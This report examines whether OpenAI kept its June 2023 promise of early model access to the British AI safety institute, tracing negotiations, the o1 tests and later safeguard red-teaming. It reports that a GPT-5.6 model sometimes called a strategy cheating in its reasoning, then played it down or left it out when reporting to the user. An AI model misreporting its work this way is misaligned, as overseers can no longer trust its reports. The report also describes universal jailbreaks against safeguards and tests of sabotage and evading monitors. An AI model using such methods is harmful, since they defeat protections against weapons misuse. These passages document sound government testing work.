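# Whether OpenAI kept its June 2023 promise of early model access to the British government

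## What was promised in June 2023

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that three AI companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models. They were OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The government wanted its own researchers to test advanced AI systems for dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so that it would not have to rely on the companies' word. The promise was not legally binding, so each company could drop it.

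Whether OpenAI kept its part of the promise is hard to establish because a politician announced it in one sentence of a speech, and neither his government nor the companies published its terms. The government also does not publish a tally of its tests. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI and three other companies had let British testers see their newest models before release. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

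The testing body has had four names. The government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, according to Computer Weekly. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, a minister told the UK Parliament. Sunak made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It has been the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Our fourth progress report*. In this report, "the institute" refers to the body under any of these names.

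### From Downing Street to London Tech Week

The promise goes back to a meeting at 10 Downing Street on 24 May 2023 between Sunak and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the official record, a joint statement from the same day in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the executives discussed the risks of the technology and the voluntary measures their companies were considering, and "agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce". The statement does not mention access to models.

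TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a fuller account twenty months later. It reports that Sunak surprised the visiting executives by raising the risks of AI, invited them to a summit that November, and got each of them to agree to give his government "prerelease access" to their latest models. TIME cites two people with knowledge of the meeting for the conversation about risk but gives no source for the agreement on access. If TIME is right, the executives agreed to something firmer than Sunak later announced.

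Sunak made the announcement about three weeks after the meeting, at London Tech Week, an industry conference. He said the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models" "for research and safety purposes", according to the government transcript, *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). The aims were to build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and to understand the opportunities and risks of the systems, he said, before moving on to the summit.

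### What the words can mean

Each part of that phrase has a weak and a strong reading that a reasonable person could defend.

| Sunak's words | Weakest reasonable reading | Strongest reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| "committed" | The executives agreed to cooperate and could change their minds | Each company gave a firm undertaking that holds until it openly withdraws it |
| "early or priority" | The government goes to the front of the queue, possibly after launch | The government tests before release, with time to act on what it finds |
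| "access" | An account on the company's own servers | The model itself, on government computers |
| "models" | Some models, which the company picks | Every major new model |
| "for research and safety purposes" | A limit on what the government may do with the access | A standard: the access must be good enough for serious safety tests |

The word "or" in Sunak's phrase "early or priority access" weakens the promise most. Suppose OpenAI releases a model and, being short of computing power, limits how many questions each customer may ask, but exempts the institute so that its researchers can run thousands of test questions. The researchers would have priority access but not early access, because any subscriber could already have misused the model, and the researchers' findings would come too late to affect the decision to release it. Sunak's phrase, read literally, covers this case, so OpenAI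 could have kept its word without ever showing the institute an unreleased model.

That reading is ungenerous, but Sunak's stated aims do not rule it out. Researchers can build better evaluations using a model that is already on sale, and he said nothing about delaying or blocking a release. The best evidence against it is TIME's account of the May meeting, in which the point was access before release. "Early" is also vague, because Sunak named no minimum period. A company that hands over a model the evening before launch has given early access, though the testers could do little with it.

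He also did not say who would receive the access. Tech Monitor took him to mean "UK researchers" and expected some of the work to go to British academic institutions. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) took him to mean the government, and added that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. He gave no end date, so it is unclear whether the promise was meant to cover models that OpenAI would release years later under a different prime minister. Both outlets shortened the promise to "early access", Tech Monitor in its opening line and The Next Web in its headline, which left out a second, easier way to keep it.

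### The bargaining over access

A small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant. According to TIME, the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. Officials did not know whether they would get the model weights, the learned numbers that would let them run a model and examine its insides without the company. They also did not know whether the models would run on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets. The alternative was a link to a model on the company's own machines, where the company could watch the tests.

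The government asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. Weights are their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft by hostile actors. They also feared that giving weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others, democratic or not. Officials then concluded that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake. TIME concludes that the companies held the power in this relationship, since the institute could do nothing without their goodwill.

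In TIME's account, all this happened in the weeks after the speech, but reports from the autumn suggest that the two sides had still not settled what "access" meant more than three months later. On 29 September, Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) summarised a *Financial Times* story, based on unnamed sources, in which officials were still negotiating with OpenAI and DeepMind to examine the inner workings of their models. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the newspaper. An Anthropic spokesperson said that sharing weights would have "significant security implications" and that the company was looking at delivering its model through an API instead, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*. An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send questions to a model that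 stays on the company's servers.

This is hard to reconcile with what the taskforce had written earlier that month. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce's first progress report, credited Sunak's announcement and said the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that its researchers would not be constrained in evaluating models. Sunak had not said "deep". The taskforce may have known of unpublished terms. More likely it was describing what it hoped to get, since the newspaper's sources called these "open and unresolved research questions" three weeks later.

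By the end of October, OpenAI (2023) had written in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, a paper for the November summit, that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone but Microsoft, its technology partner. Outsiders got access by API. So within five months of the speech, OpenAI had ruled out the strongest reading of "access", in which the government would receive the weights.

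The government probably lost little at first by not having the models' weights, because few of its staff could have used them. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September that after eleven weeks he had ten people with real expertise in frontier AI (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). When he arrived, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning. Even in January 2025, TIME found that the institute lacked the infrastructure and expertise, as well as the access, to study the weights of leading models. But Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the magazine that some experiments were possible only inside the companies, "at least with the current level of access". He also said, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future".

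Because the institute tested models through the companies' servers, the companies could snoop on the tests. A company that can see the test questions can adjust its model to pass them, hiding unsafe behaviour instead of removing it. According to TIME, the two sides compromised. The companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would type no classified information into the models and would use stand-ins instead. Irving gave the example of a harmless virus, since a model that can give detailed laboratory advice about it can do the same for a dangerous one. TIME describes these terms for the companies as a group, so OpenAI's may have differed in important ways.

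### Whether OpenAI itself promised anything

Whether OpenAI made a promise at all is disputed. In 2024, when critics accused OpenAI and other companies of breaking their promises, sceptics replied that they could find no evidence of a commitment beyond an ambiguous statement by Sunak, who had reason to exaggerate his success. Others answered that people in AI policy, including some at the institute, had spoken of such commitments as real. They added that if a company knows many people wrongly believe it made a promise, it has some duty to correct them. The recollections are hearsay, and the sceptics had a point about the lack of written evidence.

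When Tech Monitor asked the three companies in June 2023 how the access would work, only Anthropic replied, saying just that it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating. In October OpenAI published two documents for the British government's summit, neither of which mentioned the June promise or the taskforce. The shorter one, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, referred to voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other AI companies had made to the White House in July. The longer one reported OpenAI's progress on those commitments. In it OpenAI described giving the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. That would have been a natural place to mention early access for the British government.

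Altman had another opportunity to mention the promise on 2 November, when the government collected statements of support for the new institute. He praised its potential contribution to measuring risks and wrote that "we look forward to working with the Institute in this effort", but did not mention models. No known OpenAI statement from 2023 acknowledges the promise. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the commitments the company made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits but omits the June 2023 promise.

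TIME, however, reported that the wording "had been negotiated with the labs". The claim is a single unsourced sentence from one outlet, but it fits the other evidence. Sunak named OpenAI publicly, to a technology industry audience, and there is no record of the company objecting. The phrase "early or priority" also looks negotiated, because a prime minister writing his own line would probably have just said "early", which is shorter and sounds better.

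OpenAI most likely did make a commitment, in the same vague words Sunak used. It is fair to hold the company to those words, but no one has produced enough evidence to hold it to the strong reading of each one. The main support for the strong reading of "early" is still TIME's account of a private meeting.

### The Bletchley agreement

Critics have often confused the June promise with a second agreement, reached at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. A week before the summit, Sunak spoke of the June promise as already fulfilled, saying in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the companies "have already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". At Bletchley he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together before release. He then welcomed, in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*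 (2023), the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* called the agreement "historic" and said the testing would take place both before and after release.

Unlike the June promise, this agreement has a published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which is much milder than the speeches. OpenAI is listed as a participant, along with Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several others. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that rigorous assessment should take place before and after deployment, and stated a "shared ambition" to work together to put this into practice. The text does not include the "privileged access" that Sunak welcomed, and no company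 undertook to give the British institute any model.

In one clause, governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries". OpenAI develops its models in the United States, so under this clause the most direct part in checking them fell to the American government, which had announced its own safety institute that same week. The governments added that this did not reduce the responsibilities of countries where companies deploy the models, so Britain still had a role, though a less clearly defined one.

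Billy Perrigo, who later wrote TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting, reported on the day that Sunak had not explained how the new agreement differed from the June commitment, "if at all" (*U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, 2023). Perrigo also reported that Sunak had not said whether governments would receive model weights or only API access. Sunak's office did not immediately reply to Perrigo's request for comment.

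In June Sunak said that three companies, which he named, had committed to giving access to their models, but he did not say that the access would come before release. At Bletchley in November the participants endorsed assessment before release, but the companies made no specific commitments. When reports appeared in 2024 that OpenAI had not let the institute test its upcoming models, critics tended to combine the commitment from June with the timing from November, and to accuse the company of breaking a promise that appears in no published document. The closest thing to that promise is what TIME says the three executives agreed to in May.

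## Whether OpenAI gave early access before September 2024

In the fifteen months after Sunak's speech, OpenAI released three main language models, and no public source shows that the institute had any of them before release. The first documented case of early access is o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had given the British and American institutes "early access to a research version of this model".

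| Model | Release date | Public evidence that the institute had it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper GPT-4 that could take in longer documents | 6 November 2023 | None |
| GPT-4o, a faster model that also handled speech and images | 13 May 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o | 18 July 2024 | None |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's launch announcement |

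Early access to the first three models could have gone unrecorded, because OpenAI published little about how it tested them. A company usually credits outside testers in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card in August 2024, nearly three months after releasing the model. The system cards listed in OpenAI's February 2025 update include none for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o mini.

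The institute did not try to test every model, either. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), it chose models by their estimated risk, taking into account the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. So if the institute never tested a model, that does not necessarily mean OpenAI withheld it.

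GPT-4o matters most of the three. GPT-4o mini was a smaller version of a model already on sale. GPT-4 Turbo came out four days after the Bletchley summit, so the taskforce, still small, would have had to test it while preparing for the summit. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* says that by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one model before its launch. GPT-4o was OpenAI's new flagship and was available to free users, so a promise of early access to OpenAI's models should have covered it.

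### The reports of April 2024

On 19 April 2024 the news site Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter and took it as a strong sign that AI companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests.

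The newsletter has better evidence about Anthropic and Meta than about OpenAI. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on the market, without giving the institute time to test it. Its co-founder Jack Clark said on the record that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta was an American company and should only have to follow American rules. Neither denied the story. The newsletter quotes nobody from OpenAI, so it adds no evidence about OpenAI to the original report.

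The report also appeared more than three weeks before GPT-4o did. In the committee's paraphrase, the three companies had "yet to grant access" to unreleased models, so OpenAI could still have shared GPT-4o before its release. Three weeks would have been enough by OpenAI's own standards. According to the o1-preview system card (OpenAI, 2024), METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, first received an early version 17 days before the release.

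A participant in an online forum wrote that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the reports very wrong. These people had said that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early, but that they could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. The secrecy is plausible, but the claim is weak evidence about OpenAI because it is a second-hand account from unnamed people, and the writer would not say which of the two companies was involved. The claim could also be true of Anthropic alone, since TIME later counted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that the institute had tested before launch.

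The institute had more direct knowledge, and its statements fit the April reports fairly well. In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute wrote that it had begun "pre-deployment testing" on "advanced AI systems", without naming any. Its May progress report said that it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", referring to only one model, and that the Chancellor had announced this in the Budget earlier that year. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, since three people told TIME that the institute had tested it before launch. If so, the institute's account matches Politico's, in which Google DeepMind was the only company to have given access.

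The UK AI Safety Institute published that progress report on 20 May, a week after OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-4o. The institute no longer had to hide the model's existence, and reporting a test of it would have been a good answer to the critics. But the institute wrote only that it had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release, which could mean anything from a finished test to a series of meetings, and that it would share more in due course.

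Figures published later do not show whether OpenAI gave early access before September 2024. *Our First Year*, written in November 2024 by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, said that the institute had evaluated 16 models and that OpenAI was among the companies that had worked with it. But it did not say how many of the 16 the institute had tested before release, and it mentioned that the institute regularly tested models already on the market. TIME put the number tested before launch at "at least three" and named Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. That wording allows for an earlier OpenAI model, but nobody has named one.

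The best evidence against any earlier access comes from OpenAI. In its o1-preview announcement, the company called the early access "an important first step in our partnership" that would help establish a process for testing future models. The passage was meant to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, so the company had good reason to mention any earlier cooperation. "Partnership" could have referred only to the new agreements, with informal cooperation before them, but this seems unlikely given the institute's silence about GPT-4o.

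OpenAI therefore probably gave the institute no early access to a major model in the fifteen months after its June 2023 promise. It could still have kept the promise by giving the institute priority access to released models. The institute tested five publicly available models in April 2024, but neither side has said what access OpenAI gave it, or whether that access was better than what a paying customer could buy.

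### What ministers would confirm

Members of Parliament tried and failed to find out which models the institute had tested. On 17 April 2024, two days before the Politico story, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, took questions in the Commons and did not confirm which models the institute would test before release. On 9 May another minister, Viscount Camrose, answered a written question about how the institute would report its findings. He said it would make them available to Parliament "where it is appropriate to do so", given the need to protect proprietary, sensitive and national security information, according to Parallel Parliament.

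In a report published on 28 May, the Commons science committee then said it was "concerned by suggestions" that the institute could not get access to unreleased models. It wrote that this, if true, would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. The committee had no evidence of its own on the point. It cited Politico and qualified the claim each time with "if true" or "if accurate", though people have sometimes treated the report as confirmation that OpenAI withheld its models.

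The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government for the facts that would have settled the matter:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found
- whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make changes that they were asked for
- which models the institute had been unable to get, and why
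- the names of any developers that had refused access, with their reasons

A refusal, the committee added, would breach the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. That overstates the agreement's published text.

Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the department did not respond when the publication asked whether the institute had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide. Sunak then lost the general election that summer, and a Labour government became responsible for replying.

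The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the committee's report. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary, *Governance of AI*, the government wrote that the institute continued to work with several developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. *Governance of AI*, a summary by a second law firm, Wiggin, adds that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with developers for testing before and after release. Neither summary mentions a list of models or the name of any company that had refused.

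The second summary contains the more useful detail. If the government was still securing agreements in January 2025, at least some access was not yet settled nineteen months after Sunak's speech. The summary does not name the companies that had yet to agree, and OpenAI may not have been among them.

Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding test results and, before a launch, a model's name. It is harder to see what secrecy protects once a model has been on sale for eight months, as GPT-4o had by then. The government also had a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," the institute's Geoffrey Irving told TIME that same month. He added that such a relationship was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". If the government had named a company that refused access, it would have risked losing any access that company might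 later give.

### What the companies wanted to know

In February 2024, two months before the reports of missing access, the *Financial Times* reported that AI companies wanted the institute to speed up its tests and explain them. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), a China Daily article about that report, says the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Sources close to the companies also pointed out that they had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the results. The article lists OpenAI among the companies that had signed up at Bletchley, but it does not attribute any particular complaint to OpenAI.

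These were fair questions. If a company plans to launch a model in three weeks and the institute asks for five, the company can either delay the launch while competitors go ahead or launch on time and be accused of ignoring the government. If the tests reveal a danger, the company needs to know whether the institute will advise it, ask it to fix the model, or make the finding public.

The official answers were vague. Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said the institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and would expect them to take "any relevant action" before launch. In Gale's account, neither Hogarth nor the spokesperson said how long a test would take. The institute had also said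 that it was not responsible for release decisions and would not declare any system safe, so a company that submitted a model could learn of problems but could not have the model certified as safe.

Other objections appeared in April. According to the Center for AI Safety, people at the companies worried that testing might leak trade secrets or slow down releases. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, defended the government's case for testing before the Commons science committee, saying that companies should not be "marking their own homework". He pointed to the commercial pressure on them to rush to market.

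These difficulties explain a slow start at OpenAI better than a fifteen-month gap. The company had already given an outside group early access to GPT-4, so it knew how to arrange such tests and had accepted the risk of leaks at least once. Testing by a government raises further problems, such as classified questions, but OpenAI has not publicly given these or any other reasons for the gap. It is unclear whether the company refused a request, let talks drag on or never received a firm request.

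### The agreements of August 2024

The gap closed soon after OpenAI came to terms with the American government. In the summer of 2024 OpenAI said that it would give the US institute early access to its next major model, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI collaborates with US AI Safety Institute for early safety testing*. On 29 August the US institute announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and another with Anthropic. Each set up a framework for it to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the American agency that housed the US institute.)

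This was much clearer than any public commitment Britain had obtained. The American announcement specified "major new models" and access "prior to and following their public release", two points that Sunak had left vague. It mentioned the British institute once, as a partner the Americans would work closely with when giving the companies feedback on safety. It did not say that Britain would receive any models.

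Two weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview and disclosed that both institutes had seen a "research version" of it. OpenAI did not say when they got this version, how long they had with it or how it differed from the public one. It described the access as a way of putting the new agreements into effect. If access began only after the American announcement, the institutes had at most 14 days.

METR's experience suggests how much testers could do in that time. It received an early version on 26 August and the o1-preview model on 3 September, and tested until 9 September. According to OpenAI's system card, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do, partly because small changes to the testing software produced large improvements. The institutes had more staff but may have had less time. Their access was early, though perhaps not early enough for a thorough test.

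It is less clear whether the British institute had this access in its own right, because OpenAI described the arrangement in two different ways. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had "recently formalized agreements with the U.S. and U.K. AI Safety Institutes", which suggests one agreement with each. Its February 2025 update has the heading "Agreements with US and UK AI Safety Institutes", but the text below describes only the agreement of 29 August with the US institute, which allowed OpenAI to collaborate on research and testing with that institute "as well as with its partner the UK AI Safety Institute". This could mean that OpenAI had signed with both institutes, or that its agreement with the US institute also covered work with the British one. The links in that passage lead only to American government pages.

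OpenAI could easily have let the US institute bring in its British partner, because in April 2024 the two governments had signed a memorandum committing their institutes to work together on safety testing. But the September wording is plainer, and OpenAI wrote it within weeks of the events. The American announcement also gave Britain no right to receive models, so OpenAI must have agreed to British access in some other form.

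The British institute most likely had its own agreement with OpenAI, reached at about the same time as the American one. Neither side is known to have published the agreement's text or date, so its terms may have been weaker than the Americans'. The timing suggests that the American deal helped bring about the British one, because OpenAI gave Britain early access within two weeks of the announcement in Washington, after more than fourteen months in which none is documented.

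## What access OpenAI gave from September 2024 to August 2026

After o1-preview, the institute worked on at least five more OpenAI releases before the public could use them: o1 in late 2024, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. OpenAI was by then giving some early access, but its usefulness is harder to judge. It depends on how long testers have the model, which could be two days or two months, whether the company's protections are switched on, and whether testers can see the reasoning behind the model's answers.

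OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) dates the company's voluntary agreements with both institutes to August 2024. There is no sign that OpenAI relaxed its refusal to hand over model weights.

### The o1 test

The best-documented case is o1, the full version of the model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. The two governments' institutes tested it together and described the work in a joint technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). (AISI stood for AI Safety Institute in both countries.)

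OpenAI gave the testers an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The missing safeguards may have helped the testing, because a model that refuses to attempt a hacking task gives no evidence of whether it could do it. The faults with tools were a bigger problem. In most of the tests, o1 worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task, then repeatedly ran its commands on a virtual computer and returned the results until it finished or ran out of time. A model that garbles a command can fail a task it could otherwise do.

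Staff at the institutes therefore spent part of their time fixing technical problems. They began with trial runs on a set of practice tasks and checked the results for signs that such problems were holding o1 back. After adjusting the prompts and the virtual computers, they ran the full tests. Some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks to reduce them, ran everything again and wrote up the results. All this had to fit into what the report calls a "limited period of access". Neither the institutes nor OpenAI published the length of that period.

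The version the institutes tested was probably close to the final one. In the o1 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had improved the model's format and instruction following between a near-final version and the release. Those improvements match the faults the institutes had found. OpenAI judged that earlier test results still applied to the released model, but the institutes warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of their tests.

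The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before it released o1 on 5 December. The system card mentioned the tests in one sentence but left out the results, which the institutes published on 18 December. Neither side has said whether OpenAI changed anything in response to the findings.

The published results compare o1 with models that were already on sale:

| Test | Design | o1 | Best comparison model |
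|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (American) | 40 public competition tasks, ten attempts each; share solved at least once | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges (British), easier level | For people with technical skills but little knowledge of security; ten attempts each | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges (British), apprentice level | For people with one to three years' professional experience; ten attempts each | 36% or 46% | 46% |
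| Software engineering (British) | Tasks such as repairing a faulty server; average success per attempt | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (British) | Tasks such as finding information and interpreting data; average success per attempt | 57% | 58% |
| Machine learning (American) | Improving an AI model; 100% equals the best human result | 48% | 49% |

The apprentice-level row has two figures for o1 because the technical report is inconsistent. Its summary of the cyber findings gives 46%, while its detailed results give 36%, as does the web summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The 36% figure is hard to reconcile with the report's count of 13 tasks at this level, since five successes would be 38% and six would be 46%. On either figure, o1 did no better than the best comparison model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

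The institutes found that o1 performed about as well as existing models except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges in the American set that no other model solved. The cryptography samples were small, however, and the American hacking scores each have a standard error of about eight percentage points.

The British institute did not publish its biology findings, so the public cannot judge what British access achieved in this field. There are good reasons to keep quiet about what a model can do with pathogens. The American institute did publish its findings, reporting that o1 did worse than human experts on four of five sets of research questions and about as well on the fifth.

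A test like this also cannot show that a model is safe. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their results did not indicate whether o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured some of its abilities in three fields, on an unfinished version, and had not studied how likely anyone was to misuse it. The British team added that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities. That limit matters most for a safety decision, because attackers can keep trying new methods for months after the release. Most of the British hacking tasks were at the two lowest levels of difficulty. Only two required expert skill, and none required the skill of state hackers.

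The o1 test was "early" even by a fairly demanding standard, since OpenAI had the findings before it released the model. The "access" was less adequate, because the testers had too little time with a faulty version to say how dangerous the model could be.

### Safeguard testing from May 2025

In May 2025 the institute's researchers began trying to get past the protections meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons. Their earlier work with OpenAI had measured what its models could do. The products they tested included ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model. The researchers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that each work on many forbidden requests.

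This work needed far more from OpenAI than a link to a model. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company supplied:

- prototypes of its safeguards that were not public
- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger, so that testers could see why an attack had failed
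- the option to switch off some protections and test the others separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking the testers out.

The institute repeatedly attacked a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI repaired parts of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. It also closed gaps through which harmful material could pass unchecked.

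OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the testing. Someone with enough skill could still develop a universal jailbreak, but doing so set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. The testers also had inside information, so some of the weaknesses they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

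Nearly all of this detail comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the main point, crediting OpenAI and Anthropic with giving the institute the "in-depth model access" it needed, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The American government also endorsed the account in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US institute's name since 2025.

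OpenAI and the British government signed a memorandum of understanding in July 2025. The safeguard testing had begun two months earlier, so OpenAI did not need the memorandum to start giving this access.

It is less clear how the work fits the June 2023 promise, which was about models. OpenAI uses the phrase "early access" only for the US institute, which had ChatGPT Agent before release. The British institute had access to unreleased safeguards and some model variants, but OpenAI does not say whether these included GPT-5 or whether the institute measured GPT-5's abilities before August.

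OpenAI argues that continuing collaborations can go deeper than one-off tests before a launch. The institute's work in the summer of 2025 supports that. It had months instead of a short window, and its findings led to known fixes, whereas no one can show that its testing of o1 did. But the arrangement also suited OpenAI, which received skilled government help in fixing its products and, because it did not tie the work to any one launch, took on no duty to submit its next model. A government still needs access to a new model to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon.

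### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, OpenAI gave the institute a version representative of the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests about hacking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This was a clear improvement on the faulty o1. On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% at least once in five attempts, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error were wide. The institute let the model use up to 50 million tokens (fragments of words) on each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

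In the safeguard tests, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the version it sent back for checking had a configuration fault. The institute could not verify that the final protections worked, and OpenAI released the model without that check. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks confirmed in other outside testers' campaigns. But the British government had to rely on OpenAI's word about whether it blocked the institute's own jailbreak, which early access was supposed to make unnecessary.

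OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, describes the institute's early access to Sol, the largest of three new models. The institute tested Sol's hacking skills, whether it would sabotage safety research, and how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. It had Sol's full written reasoning for these tests, which it had not had for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. Sol sometimes described a strategy as cheating in its reasoning and then played it down or left it out when reporting to the user, which a tester who saw only the final messages could have missed.

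Sol was also better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. The institute added that real networks are larger and more complex than the simulated one.

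For the safeguard tests, OpenAI again supplied the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies, and live feedback on what its classifiers had flagged. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

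OpenAI released the model anyway and said that testing would continue. It argued that its protections work in layers, so an attacker who gets past one may still lose their account, and that models of this kind currently help defenders more than attackers. Those are serious arguments, and the June 2023 promise gave Britain no veto. But even with generous access, the institute could only warn OpenAI that its safeguards would probably fail again, while OpenAI decided whether that was acceptable.

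The American government had more effect on the timing of GPT-5.6's release. At its request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners. It is unclear whether the British institute had the model before this limited preview or only before the general public did.

The length of the institute's access is also still unknown. The system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 give no dates for it, though OpenAI published dates for some private testers. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and four private groups began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June, more than a month before the wide release.

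### Which releases the institute saw early

The table covers OpenAI's main releases up to August 2026. A release marked "Not checked" is still an open question, because its system card may answer it.

| Release | Date | Pre-release access for the institute | Kind of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Yes | Capability tests on an early version | US AISI and UK AISI |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Not checked | | |
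| o3 | April 2025 | Not checked | | |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Yes, to safeguards | Tests of protections against biological misuse | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes, to safeguards | Tests of protections against biological misuse | OpenAI |
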